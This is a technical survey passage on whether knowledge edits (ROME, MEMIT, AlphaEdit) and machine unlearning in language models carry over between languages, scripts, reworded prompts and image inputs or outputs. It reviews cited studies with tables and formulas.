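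Next come the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" and the value $v_*$ for "Paris". Many weight changes would deliver the residual $r = v_* - W k_*$, and ROME picks the one that disturbs other facts least. If the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text, it solves

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \|\Delta W K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta W k_* = r$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2\,\Delta W\, C = \lambda k_*^{\top}$, where $C = KK^{\top}$ and $\lambda$ is a vector of multipliers. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and using the constraint to find $\lambda$ gives the ROME formula from the first section. The factor $C^{-1}$ shifts the edit away from directions that many stored keys share and toward directions that few of them share.

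Two languages can therefore look equally close to English in the middle layers and still receive very different shares of an edit. Suppose keys have two coordinates and ordinary text uses the first more heavily, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. If the English key is $(1, 1)$, a key of $(1, 0)$ from one language and a key of $(0, 1)$ from another both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it. But the first receives a share of $\alpha = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ of the edit, and the second receives $1/1.25 = 0.8$.

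A German question about where the Space Needle is contains the name in the same letters, so its key should be fairly similar to the English one. Hindi writes the name in another script, and Chinese translates it, so the model has to build the key from entirely different tokens. Even if the key does match, $r$ came from a search for a vector that produces the English word "Paris", and that vector may not produce the Hindi word.

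Tying an edit to a name also causes problems within English. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT overfit to the subject in more than half of cases for every model tested, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B.

### Early results and the effect of script

*Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022) made edits in English and tested them on facts in up to 53 languages. Success varied between languages, but it varied less when the researchers trained the editing method on parallel text. In one example from *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), an English edit to BLOOM-3b made Steve Jobs an employee of Microsoft. The probability of "Microsoft" over "Apple" rose from 7% to 63% in English and from 7% to 66% in Spanish, but only from 18% to 25% in Hungarian and from 1% to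 3% in Greek. The model's factual answers in Spanish already agreed fairly well with its English ones.

However, agreement between two languages before an edit did not reliably predict whether the edit would spread from one to the other. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) changed 500 known facts in each of 13 languages to false answers, mainly with MEMIT, and counted how often a successful edit also produced the false answer in each other language. Most of the models they tested gave answers that agreed more between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among Cyrillic languages, but edits spread more among the Cyrillic languages. A model can evidently learn the same fact separately in two languages.

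Edits carried over much more often between languages that share a script. Between those languages, an average of 37.6% of edits carried over in Mistral-7B, the best model on this measure. Between languages with different scripts, the best average was 8.4%, in BLOOM-7B. In a version of Mistral with extra Hebrew training, edits made in English worked 83% of the time in English but carried over to Hebrew only 6% of the time. Edits made in Hebrew worked in Hebrew 90% of the time, so an inability to write the answers in Hebrew can't explain the low rate.

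Languages that share a script are often related, and they tend to spell names alike. For example, an Italian town's name and the answer to a question about it may be spelled the same in French and English. Comparing one language written in two scripts helps separate the effect of script from that of other similarities between languages. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found the fewest factual conflicts between English and German, more between English and what seems to be Hindi in Latin letters, and the most between English and ordinary Hindi. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) notes that Indonesian, which uses Latin letters, shares facts with English better than other Asian languages do. Neither result involves edits, but both suggest that spelling matters apart from how closely two languages are related.

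### A benchmark where half is nothing

Translated test sets often contain names that are obscure in the target language. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) therefore starts from 1,010 facts rooted in Chinese culture, with English versions written afterwards. The table gives Llama-3-8B's scores on the edited facts after 1,000 edits with MEMIT or the related method PMET.

| Edits made with | Score in English (%) | Score in Chinese (%) |
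|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, in English | 75.5 | 44.4 |
| MEMIT, in Chinese | 19.6 | 63.2 |
| PMET, in English | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| PMET, in Chinese | 19.5 | 41.8 |

I think MEMIT's edits carried over almost nothing between English and Chinese, in either direction. This is an inference, because the main results include no scores for unedited models, but the PMET results support it. PMET evidently failed here, since the English score was the same whether its edits were made in English or in Chinese. An unedited model would therefore probably score about 20% in English and 43% in Chinese, perhaps because the scoring gives credit for single correct tokens. If so, MEMIT's English edits raised the Chinese score by only about one point, although that score seems to show more than half of their effect carrying over, and its Chinese edits didn't raise the English score. A Chinese-trained version of Llama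 2 shows a similar pattern.

Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes. English and Chinese edits of the same facts had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.04, and editing in both languages at once gave almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. They conclude that the model stores facts for each language in a separate subspace, which may be too strong. For a single edit, the change is the residual multiplied by the reweighted key, so the similarity of two changes is the similarity of their residuals times the similarity of their keys. If each were 0.2, the product would be 0.04. The low figure therefore doesn't show whether the keys, the residuals or both differ between the languages.

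### Two ways for an edit to miss

Verma and colleagues separate these two possibilities. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using versions of two standard sets of facts, zsRE and CounterFact, in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The table shows AlphaEdit's results in Llama on CounterFact. The "log odds" compare the new answer with the old one.

| | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
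|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than old after an English edit (%) | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Rise in log odds after an English edit | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Rise in log odds after an edit in the language of the question | 7.86 | 2.08 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.19 |

The first row makes transfer look much better than it is. A rise of 7.86 multiplies the odds by about 2,600, and a rise of 4.63 multiplies them by about 100. In Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, the English edit raised the odds by at most a third. In many of those cases, the new answer may already have been more probable before the edit, if the model didn't know the fact well in that language.

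The last row is harder to compare because AlphaEdit was weak in these three languages even when the edit was made in the language tested. English edits changed German answers more than German edits did. But English wasn't always the best source language. German edits raised the log odds in Chinese by 0.59, compared with 0.16 for English edits, though the order was reversed on zsRE.

To explain the losses, Verma and colleagues compare the effect of an English edit in another language with that of an edit made directly in that language. The first failure is that the English edit barely moves the representation. They measure this with $\alpha$, the share of the English residual $r_1$ that reaches the other language's key. It peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. When they edited 50 facts at once with MEMIT, leakage from the other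 edits also interfered with the weak signal. This interference reached 8 to 20 times the size of the intended signal in Hindi and Urdu, compared with 4 to 5 times in German.

The second failure is that the edit moves the representation in the wrong direction. Let $r_2$ be the residual of a native edit. One can split it into a part along the English residual and a part at a right angle to it, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^{\perp}$. The gap between what the language needs and what it gets is then

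$$\frac{\|r_2 - \alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

The first term is the error in the edit's strength, which a better key could fix, and the second is the error in its direction, which scaling the English edit cannot fix. These are the averages for ROME at layer 20 in Llama.

| | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share delivered, $\alpha$ | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
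| Share needed, $\gamma$ | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Size of the right-angled part, relative to $r_1$ | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

For German, the error of strength is $(0.47 - 0.21)^2$, or about 0.07, and the error of direction is $0.91^2$, or about 0.83. Direction therefore accounts for more than 90% of the gap in German, and an even larger share in the other three languages, so most of the gap would remain even with a perfect key.

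The researchers tried to get around this by choosing the best layer separately for each of 82 facts, using knowledge of the native edit, but the perpendicular part was still 0.77 to 0.80. They also tried to predict the native residual from the English one, but none of the three kinds of predictor explained more than 4% of its variance at layer 20. In Gemma, too, direction mattered more than strength.

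### How much of the gap is about language?

As a control, Verma and colleagues computed the residual for 21 facts using an English paraphrase of the edited sentence and a version that reverses the relation (from "The capital of X is Y" to "Y is the capital of X").

| Same fact expressed as | Size of the right-angled part |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.72 |
| English, relation reversed | 0.83 |
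| German | 0.83 |
| Urdu | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 1.03 |

Most of the mismatch appears even without a change of language. It is no larger for German than for a reversed sentence in English. This may be partly because the search for a value has many solutions. Two quite different vectors can both make the model answer "Paris", so a native residual is only one of the changes that work. A large perpendicular component therefore doesn't prove that the English edit will fail.

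Across layers 12 to 24, the size of the gap was only weakly related to how far an English edit fell short of a native one, with a rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.22. ROME is also a weak basis for the analysis on CounterFact, where the new answer overtook the old one in only 50.8% of English questions, compared with 72.6% in German. On zsRE, its rates were 76.1% in English, 82.8% in German, 63.1% in Hindi, 61.5% in Urdu and 51.3% in Chinese.

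### Why aligned representations don't reliably help

If poor keys were the main problem, making each subject's keys more alike across languages should fix it. Verma and colleagues trained layers 16 to 25 to produce similar activations for the same subject in different languages and dissimilar activations for different subjects. They also trained on ordinary text prediction to limit the damage. They then repeated the ROME edits. Each cell gives the value before and after this alignment training.

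| | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share delivered, $\alpha$ | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.09 → 0.58 |
| Share needed, $\gamma$ | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| Size of the right-angled part | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| New answer more probable than old (%) | 72.6 → 61.2 | 49.6 → 50.2 | 46.7 → 59.2 | 33.6 → 39.5 |

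Alignment let far more of the edit through, but its direction stayed about as wrong as before. Alignment also overshot. Hindi, for example, needed 0.26 of the English residual and received 0.62, so the error in strength grew. When the direction and strength errors are calculated from these averages and added, the total gap rises from 0.85 to 1.03 in Hindi and from 0.81 to 0.97 in Urdu, stays about the same in Chinese, and falls slightly in German.

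Urdu improved anyway and German got worse, the opposite of what the gap would suggest. Alignment also made the English edit itself more effective, raising its success on English questions from 50.8% to 63.6%, so some of the improvement in Urdu and Chinese may not come from better transfer. With AlphaEdit, a much stronger editor in this model, alignment lowered success in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese by about six points each. It also lowered scores on a test of language understanding by four to eight points. Other methods, such as the one in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), train a model specifically to synchronize edits across languages.

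### Do facts learned from documents travel better?

A developer can also teach a fact by training the model on text that contains it. In a typical recipe, described in *Believe It or Not* (2025), the developer generates many news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new fact as true, revises them, and fine-tunes the model on them as if they were ordinary training text. Because the fact appears in many wordings, the model might store it less narrowly than a fact edited with ROME.

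Evidence from the main stage of training is discouraging. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and mixed in documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy in A} = a + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

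where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count the appearances in languages A and B. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ gives the worth of seeing a fact in the other language, compared with seeing it in the language of the question. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in a small model, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then removed every difference between the languages except the tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English, with a separate set of token numbers for the second copy. The ratio was effectively zero (−2.6%), even when both copies contained the same documents (−0.1%). It rose to 8.6% when matching tokens shared 20% of their vectors, and to 82.7% when they shared 50%. This is the clearest evidence that different tokens alone can stop facts from carrying over between languages, and it is consistent with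 the effect of script on edits.

Differences in tokens don't fully explain the results for real languages, since replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary raised the ratio only to 12.6%. Names are one likely obstacle, because words missing from the dictionary were converted letter by letter, which usually wouldn't reproduce the English spelling.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found somewhat more transfer in a model that continued its training in Persian on text with the relevant people and places removed. The model scored 39.9% on Persian questions about facts from its English training text, compared with an estimated floor of 26.0%.

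None of this work compares training on documents with editing weights directly for the same facts. The closest attempt, *DocTER* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gave editing methods either a short statement of each new fact or a press-style article containing it, in English or Chinese. Articles gave worse results throughout, including on questions in the other language, and English articles tended to work better than Chinese ones. But methods such as MEMIT first had to extract the fact from the article, so the results partly reflect how well they extracted it. It is still unknown whether fine-tuning a finished multilingual model on many documents would carry a fact further across languages than ROME does, though the pretraining results give little reason to expect this between languages with different scripts.

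### From a text edit to a picture

Some models generate both text and images, so researchers can edit a fact in text and check whether the images change too. If a developer edits a model to say that apples are blue, will it draw a blue apple when asked for "an apple"? Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, tested this with 2,971 edits in three models. In each model, a language model reads the prompt and passes its activations to a separate image generator. The edits changed either a visible attribute, such as color or shape, or a relation, such as a person's occupation. No image prompt mentioned the old or the new answer.

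The researchers checked whether the model completed the edited sentence with the first token of the new answer. They then asked it to reason about the subject before drawing, and checked whether its reasoning included the new fact. A judge model decided whether the picture showed the new fact. The table gives the percentages for PMET edits.

| Model | Edited text prompt | Fact stated in reasoning | Picture after reasoning | Picture without reasoning |
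|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 28.3 | 9.7 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 53.2 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

When the models drew without reasoning first, their pictures showed the new fact only 13% to 24% as often as their text did. These figures may overstate the edits' effect on pictures, because an unedited model will sometimes draw the new answer by chance, and the main results don't report how often that happens.

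Some of the loss happens even without images. For edited attributes, Gao and colleagues also placed the object in a realistic scene, then among other objects, and finally replaced it with something made from it. Success on text prompts fell by about 70% at the first step, although the prompt still named the object and the attribute. The reasoning stated the fact only about a tenth less often. Many edits were therefore still in the model but hard to reach with a prompt that differed from the original wording, as with the English paraphrases above. Similarly, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that prompting a model through other languages brings up stored facts that a direct question misses.

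Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the path from the language model to the image generator. A small change in activations can change the next word from "red" to "blue", but the generator needs a change that persists through the path and alters the picture in a usable direction. Using 100 PMET cases, they measured how much the generator's input changed as one minus its cosine similarity with the input from the unedited model.

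| Model | Change from the edit alone | Change with reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.018 | 0.092 |

In Ovis-U1, a fixed projection compresses the language model's output before it reaches the generator, and the researchers argue that this filters out much of the edit. When the model reasons, it puts the new fact into words, which then pass to the generator like any other prompt. Ovis-U1 had the largest increase and also gained most in its pictures, while BLIP3o-4B gained least on both measures.

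This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and adding any text to a prompt would change the signal. Repeating the measurement with an irrelevant passage of equal length would show how much of the increase comes from the fact itself. The generators also have trouble drawing some facts. OmniGen2's text gave the new fact in 52% of cases and its images showed it in 16%, so spelling out the answer was often not enough to produce a correct image. Shapes were the hardest attribute to draw and relative sizes the easiest. Among relations, occupations were the easiest to draw, since a uniform or a tool can show them, while a picture can rarely show who created something.

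The opposite test is to edit a fact in text and then ask about it with a photograph. Gao and colleagues mention a benchmark for this, TMKE, with about 3,700 cases. Given how ROME works, such questions will probably be hard. A photograph of the Space Needle doesn't contain its name, so the edit can take effect only if the model produces a key from the picture that is close to the one the name produces. A spoken question does contain the name, and a system that transcribes speech first would turn it back into the tokens used in the edit. Tests of edited facts with spoken questions are hard to find.

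## Does unlearning in one language reach the others?

Unlike ROME, unlearning has no formula for how much of the change reaches another language, because it usually fine-tunes many weights at once. To find out, researchers have to unlearn facts in one language and then ask the model about them in others.

### Learning, unlearning and asking in different languages

Xiang and colleagues used TOFU, a standard benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the researchers' training. The researchers translated the material from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and separately varied three things: the language in which a model learned the facts, the language in which it unlearned the facts about two authors, and the language of the test questions. A second model scored each answer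 from 0 to 100 on whether it meant the same as the correct one, and agreed with human raters 89% of the time.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B when the test questions were in the language it had learned the facts in. Each figure is the change in points, averaged over five choices of authors.

| Learned and tested in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
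|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English removed 41 points of knowledge learned in German, while unlearning in German removed only 17 points of knowledge learned in English. These drops are 48% and 19% of those achieved by unlearning in the language in which the knowledge was learned. The model's German score on the other 198 authors fell by only one point, so it hadn't simply become more likely to answer "I don't know" in German.

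Xiang and colleagues suggest that unlearning carries over more strongly from languages with a lot of training text, such as English and Chinese. The table supports this for English but hardly for Chinese, since unlearning in Chinese lowered scores in the other languages by between 3 and 17 points.

### Forgetting answers the model couldn't give

In the Turkish row, a model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. It is odd that training against English answers the model could rarely give did so much damage in Turkish.

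The low English score understates how many facts the model could reach from English questions. When Xiang and colleagues asked in English but told the model to reply in Turkish, its score rose by 33 points, to about 44. The model had trouble only in expressing those facts in English, so training on the English questions could also disrupt access to them from Turkish. Across all 20 language pairs, unlearning tended to carry over further when replying in the language of learning raised the score more (a moderate correlation of 0.50).

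A much larger test also found that facts carried over less when the answer was in another language than when only the question was. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models facts in one of 27 languages and tested them in up to 174 combinations of language and script. Teaching raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the language the model was taught in, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were.

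### Low starting scores

The floor effect could affect most of Xiang and colleagues' other results for Qwen, because they start from scores between 4 and 16. There are 40 questions about the two authors, so a score of 10 means about four correct answers, and a five-point drop means about two fewer.

Some of these small drops also have little to do with the forgotten authors. In the Turkish case, unlearning in English lowered the English score from 11 to 1 on those authors, but also from 11 to 4 on the authors the model should have remembered.

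One remedy is to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts, as Skow and colleagues do. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, they measure

$$\text{removal} = \frac{p_{\text{taught}} - p_{\text{unlearned}}}{p_{\text{taught}} - p_{\text{never taught}}}$$

Suppose teaching raises the probability of a correct answer in Turkish from 0.20 to 0.30, and unlearning brings it back to 0.20. The probability falls by only a third, but removal is 100% because the whole gain is gone. When both questions and answers were in other languages, removal averaged 64% for one unlearning method and 82% for another. A third method averaged 110%, so it made correct answers less likely than if the model had never learned them. Removal varied a lot between languages, and the first two methods reached 90% in only 18% and 30% of the other languages. Like normalized transfer, this measure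 becomes unstable when there is little to remove.

A better test is a model in which more knowledge crosses between languages before unlearning. Gemma2-9B, the other model that Xiang and colleagues tested, scored 86 in German on facts it had learned in English. In five cases, it scored at least 45 in one language on facts learned in another. Unlearning those facts in the language in which the model had learned them cut its scores in the other language by 77% to 91%. For facts learned in English, the German score fell from 86 to 13, and for facts learned in German, the English score fell from 53 to 5. So when a model unlearns facts in the language in which it learned them, the unlearning seems to carry over to other languages quite well.

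These Gemma figures come from single runs, and some low scores rose after unlearning, one by 30 points, so only large differences are meaningful.

Xiang and colleagues also taught both models the facts in all five languages at once, which raised every starting score to at least 82. This is their cleanest comparison. The table gives the points lost for pairs that include English.

| Unlearned in → tested in | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
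|---|---|---|
| English → German | 45 | 70 |
| German → English | 39 | 56 |
| English → Turkish | 49 | 76 |
| Turkish → English | 32 | 14 |
| English → Russian | 19 | 39 |
| Russian → English | 13 | 9 |
| English → Chinese | 8 | 11 |
| Chinese → English | 11 | 5 |

In Qwen, the gap between English and German is now well within the margin of error. The large asymmetry in the first table therefore depended partly on which language the facts came from. In Gemma, English is still by far the strongest source.

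### Suppression in the late layers

The model may have lost these facts, or it may just no longer express them. Xiang and colleagues compared Qwen's activations on the same questions before and after unlearning. The activations changed little through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply after that. In the early and middle layers, the activations for English questions and their translations also remained as similar to each other as before. Chinese was a partial exception, with visible changes from about layer 10.

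This pattern suggests suppression but doesn't establish it. Late activations have to change whenever a model is about to write "I don't know" instead of an answer, whatever the reason. Even unrelated questions had very similar activations in this model, so similarity in the middle layers could be high even if the fact were missing.

Recovering the facts is much stronger evidence. The researchers used only English questions about other authors to compute a direction that captured how unlearning changes the activations. Cancelling that change in the unlearned Qwen model restored more than half of the score it had lost in English and part of what it had lost in the other languages. In Gemma, it restored about 90% and worked across languages. Random directions had much weaker effects.

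The direction came from questions about different people, so it can't have supplied the missing answers, which must still have been in the weights. Gemma models that had unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO also recovered facts in all five languages, so the result doesn't depend on training with "I don't know" replies. The 50% and 90% are best cases, because the researchers tuned the intervention's strength on the forgotten questions themselves. But the facts that didn't come back may also still be in the weights, since one direction may not undo every kind of suppression.

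As in the earlier calculation for knowledge edits, a weight change in late layers can suppress a fact in several languages, though the effect is weaker when the language-specific part of the activations is larger. Late layers are supposed to turn meaning into the words of a particular language, but the effect of the change depends on the activations that reach them, and these still carry the concept along with the language.

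Xiang and colleagues note that their models had learned these facts in a short round of extra training. Unlearning may work differently on knowledge from the main stage of training.

### Ten languages in Aya

Two other evaluations from January 2026 were less encouraging. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU facts in ten languages, then made it unlearn the facts about two authors in one of those languages. They measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers. Their main method, GradDiff, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

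After unlearning in English, the probability fell from 0.98 to zero in English and from 0.96 to 0.24 in French, but only from 0.98 to 0.86 in Hindi. A model that had never learned about the two authors scored 0.10 in French and 0.31 in Hindi. Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly affects the language in which it is done.

They then compared transfer with three measures of the distance between languages. Syntactic distance predicted transfer best, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in the languages' inventories of speech sounds and 0.12 to 0.17 for differences in other features of their sound systems. Even 0.40 is weak and accounts for only 16% of the variation.

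They also report that unlearning in Russian affected English more than the reverse, leaving 20% of the original probability in English, compared with 38% in Russian after unlearning in English. This would contradict the idea that English is the strongest source, but it appeared with only one of their three methods. The figures were 46% and 50% with GradDiff, and 85% and 84% with NPO. The method that produced the difference also made the model lose much more of what it should have remembered when unlearning in Russian. The probability of correct answers about authors it should have remembered fell from 0.93 to 0.53, compared with 0.98 to 0.76 when unlearning in English.

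When Farashah and colleagues trained a model in English to stop choosing national stereotypes, the change carried over more widely, and the model chose stereotypes less often in all ten languages. The test was multiple-choice, and the model learned to pick "Unknown" instead. That is a simpler change than forgetting separate facts, and it probably transfers more easily.

### A pass mark that most methods miss in English

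Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, set a harder task, in which models had to forget 20 of the TOFU authors. A model passes if a statistical test comparing its answers with those of a reference model gives a p-value above 0.1, meaning that the test doesn't clearly distinguish the two. The reference is presumably a model that never learned the facts. Lizzo and Heck describe it as the original model, but the original models fail the test by a huge margin.

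One study found that most unlearning methods fail to remove facts outside the language of unlearning. But for the three main multilingual models, six of the seven methods also failed when unlearning and testing were both in English. These failures show that unlearning is hard even within one language, so they can't be used to measure how much forgetting fails to carry over to other languages.

UNLEARN, the method that passed in English, finds the directions in weight space that matter most for the chosen facts and projects them out. When applied to Llama 3 in English, it also passed in Spanish (0.20) and Italian (0.25) but failed in Hindi (0.04). *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) appears to report the same figures, so it isn't independent support.

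Lizzo and Heck also divided these weight directions into a part common to all the languages and a part specific to each. Removing the common part made the model forget in every language, while removing the part specific to one language affected mainly that language. This suggests that the languages share some of the storage for a fact. The test covers only the model's answers, not whether the facts can be recovered, so it doesn't show that this method removes knowledge that other methods only suppress.

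The three designs differ enough to explain much of the disagreement.

| | Xiang and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues | Lizzo and Heck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B | Aya-Expanse 8B | Llama 3 and 4, Mixtral, Magistral, Aya 23 |
| Languages | 5 | 10 | 5, plus Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters |
| Authors to forget | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Measure | Meaning of the answer | Probability of the correct answer | Pass or fail |
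| Possible causes examined | Script, family, training coverage | Syntax, speech sounds, training coverage | Script, training coverage |

### Damage that looks like forgetting

A low score in another language can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model's knowledge more generally. To check for this, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, matched each fact to forget with a similar one to keep, for example pairing facts about Hurricane Helene with facts about Hurricane Milton. They taught Llama-3.1-8B both sets of facts in ten languages, then made it unlearn the first set in one language at a time.

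In the nine languages not used for unlearning, NPO reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.77 to 0.11 for the facts it was meant to forget, below the 0.21 of a model that never learned them. It also reduced the overlap for facts the model should have kept, from 0.76 to 0.39. In the language used for unlearning, the overlap for those kept facts stayed at 0.74, probably because the training that protects them used only that language.

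General damage is a less likely explanation for the main results of Xiang and colleagues, because scores on the other authors barely changed in the language of learning.

Shao and colleagues also found that, with another method, unlearning in Bengali left an overlap of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left an overlap of 0.01 in Bengali.

### Script, family, syntax or training coverage?

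Script best matches how far unlearning carried over from one language to another. In the models that learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in one language written in the Latin alphabet lowered the score in another by an average of 37 points in Qwen and 45 in Gemma. For all other language pairs, the average drop was 12 points in Qwen and 9 in Gemma.

Farashah and colleagues didn't test the effect of script, but their figures show the same pattern. Unlearning in one language with GradDiff lowered the probability of the correct answer in another by an average of 65% if the two languages share a script and by 33% if they don't. Indonesian isn't related to English or French, yet unlearning carried over among the three about equally well.

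Writing one language in two scripts gives a more direct test. In an example from Skow and colleagues, a model unlearned a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters, and the probability of the correct answer to those questions fell from 0.54 to almost zero. When the same question was written in the usual Hindi script, the probability of the same answer fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Unlearning with Lizzo and Heck's method transferred between the two scripts more successfully, but after Llama 3 unlearned in English, it still passed in romanized Hindi (0.17) and failed in the usual script.

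The underlying cause may be the spelling of names, as it seems to be for knowledge edits. Names can differ even between languages that use the Latin alphabet. For example, machine translation turned the surname "Al-Kuwaiti" into "Al-Koweïtien" in French. Keeping names in Latin letters in the Russian and Chinese questions would show how much of the script effect comes from names.

Language family adds little to predicting how much unlearning in English affects another language. In both models that had learned the facts in five languages, it affected Turkish, which is unrelated to English, at least as much as German, which is closely related. But it affected Russian, a distant relative, more than Chinese.

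Syntax may explain some exceptions. In Aya, unlearning in Japanese carried over far better to Korean, which has similar syntax but a different script, than to any other language. But English and Korean also affected each other strongly, and neither syntax nor script explains that.

A language's training coverage explains which way unlearning spreads better than it explains which languages are linked. Unlearning spreads most strongly from English in Gemma and generally in Qwen, but English leads only slightly in Aya-Expanse, which its developers built for many languages. In that model, GradDiff in English lowered the probability in the other nine languages by an average of 45%, compared with 43% for French, 42% for Indonesian and 41% for Korean. High coverage also doesn't ensure that forgetting transfers easily to a language. Skow and colleagues found that most of the languages where forgetting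 transferred worst were low-resource, but Russian and Chinese were consistently among them. *μ²-Bench* (2026) measured forgetting in the languages used for unlearning and found that it was generally stronger in high-resource languages in Qwen2.5, with no steady pattern in Gemma 3.

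## Does unlearning in text reach image questions and reworded questions?

Unlearning seems to spread furthest between languages that spell names the same way. A question about a person in a photograph can leave out the name, so it is a hard test of whether unlearning removed a fact from the model or only stopped the model from giving it in reply to the name.

Liu and colleagues built such a test, UNLINK-VL, around 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects. One of its facts is that Taylor Swift was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania. The text question names her, while the image question shows her photograph and asks where the person in it was born. For unlearning, the researchers used short passages stating the facts, with either the subject's name or a picture in its place. They always tested with a different picture from the one used for unlearning.

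The paper tests gradient ascent, DPO (with a false description as the preferred answer), NPO and refusal tuning on two model families, Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B with NPO, the strongest of the four methods, when all the weights were trainable.

| | Text questions, facts to forget | Image questions, facts to forget | Text questions, facts to keep | Image questions, facts to keep |
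|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Unlearned with text | 49.8 | 71.0 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| Unlearned with pictures and text | 62.9 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 66.1 |

Unlearning with text cut accuracy by 41% on text questions but by only 14% on image questions, a normalized transfer of 0.34. Unlearning with images cut accuracy by 45% on image questions and 26% on text questions, a transfer of 0.58. In the Taylor Swift example, the model that had unlearned with text said it didn't know the exact location when the question gave her name, but answered "West Reading" when given her photograph.

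The asymmetry hardly depends on the method. The researchers ran all four methods with full training and with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Across these eight runs, transfer was 0.19 to 0.34 from text to images and 0.58 to 0.66 from images to text. The ranges for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B were almost the same.

### Forgetting or general damage?

The model also lost many of the facts it was meant to keep, which concern related people and things. Unlearning with text lowered accuracy on image questions by 11.6 points for the facts to forget and by 11.9 points for the facts to keep. The apparent transfer of 0.34 may therefore include no targeted forgetting. Across the eight runs, text unlearning never lowered image accuracy by over 2.6 points more on the facts to forget than on the facts to keep.

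Targeted forgetting generally carried over partly from pictures to text and hardly at all from text to pictures. When the unlearning used pictures, NPO lowered accuracy on text questions by 22.2 points for the facts to forget and 12.5 points for the facts to keep, a difference of about 10 points. Gradient ascent with full training was an exception, because it lowered accuracy almost equally for the facts to forget (18.3 points) and the facts to keep (17.3 points).

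This direction is surprising. If the model mapped pictures imperfectly into a space centered on text, much as other languages seem to lean toward English, edits made with text should carry over better than edits made with pictures. Training on a passage that contains a name may tie the suppression to the exact tokens of that name. A picture has no such fixed cue, so the change may have to act after the model has recognized the person, at a stage that text questions also use. This explanation is a guess, because the benchmark measures only answers.

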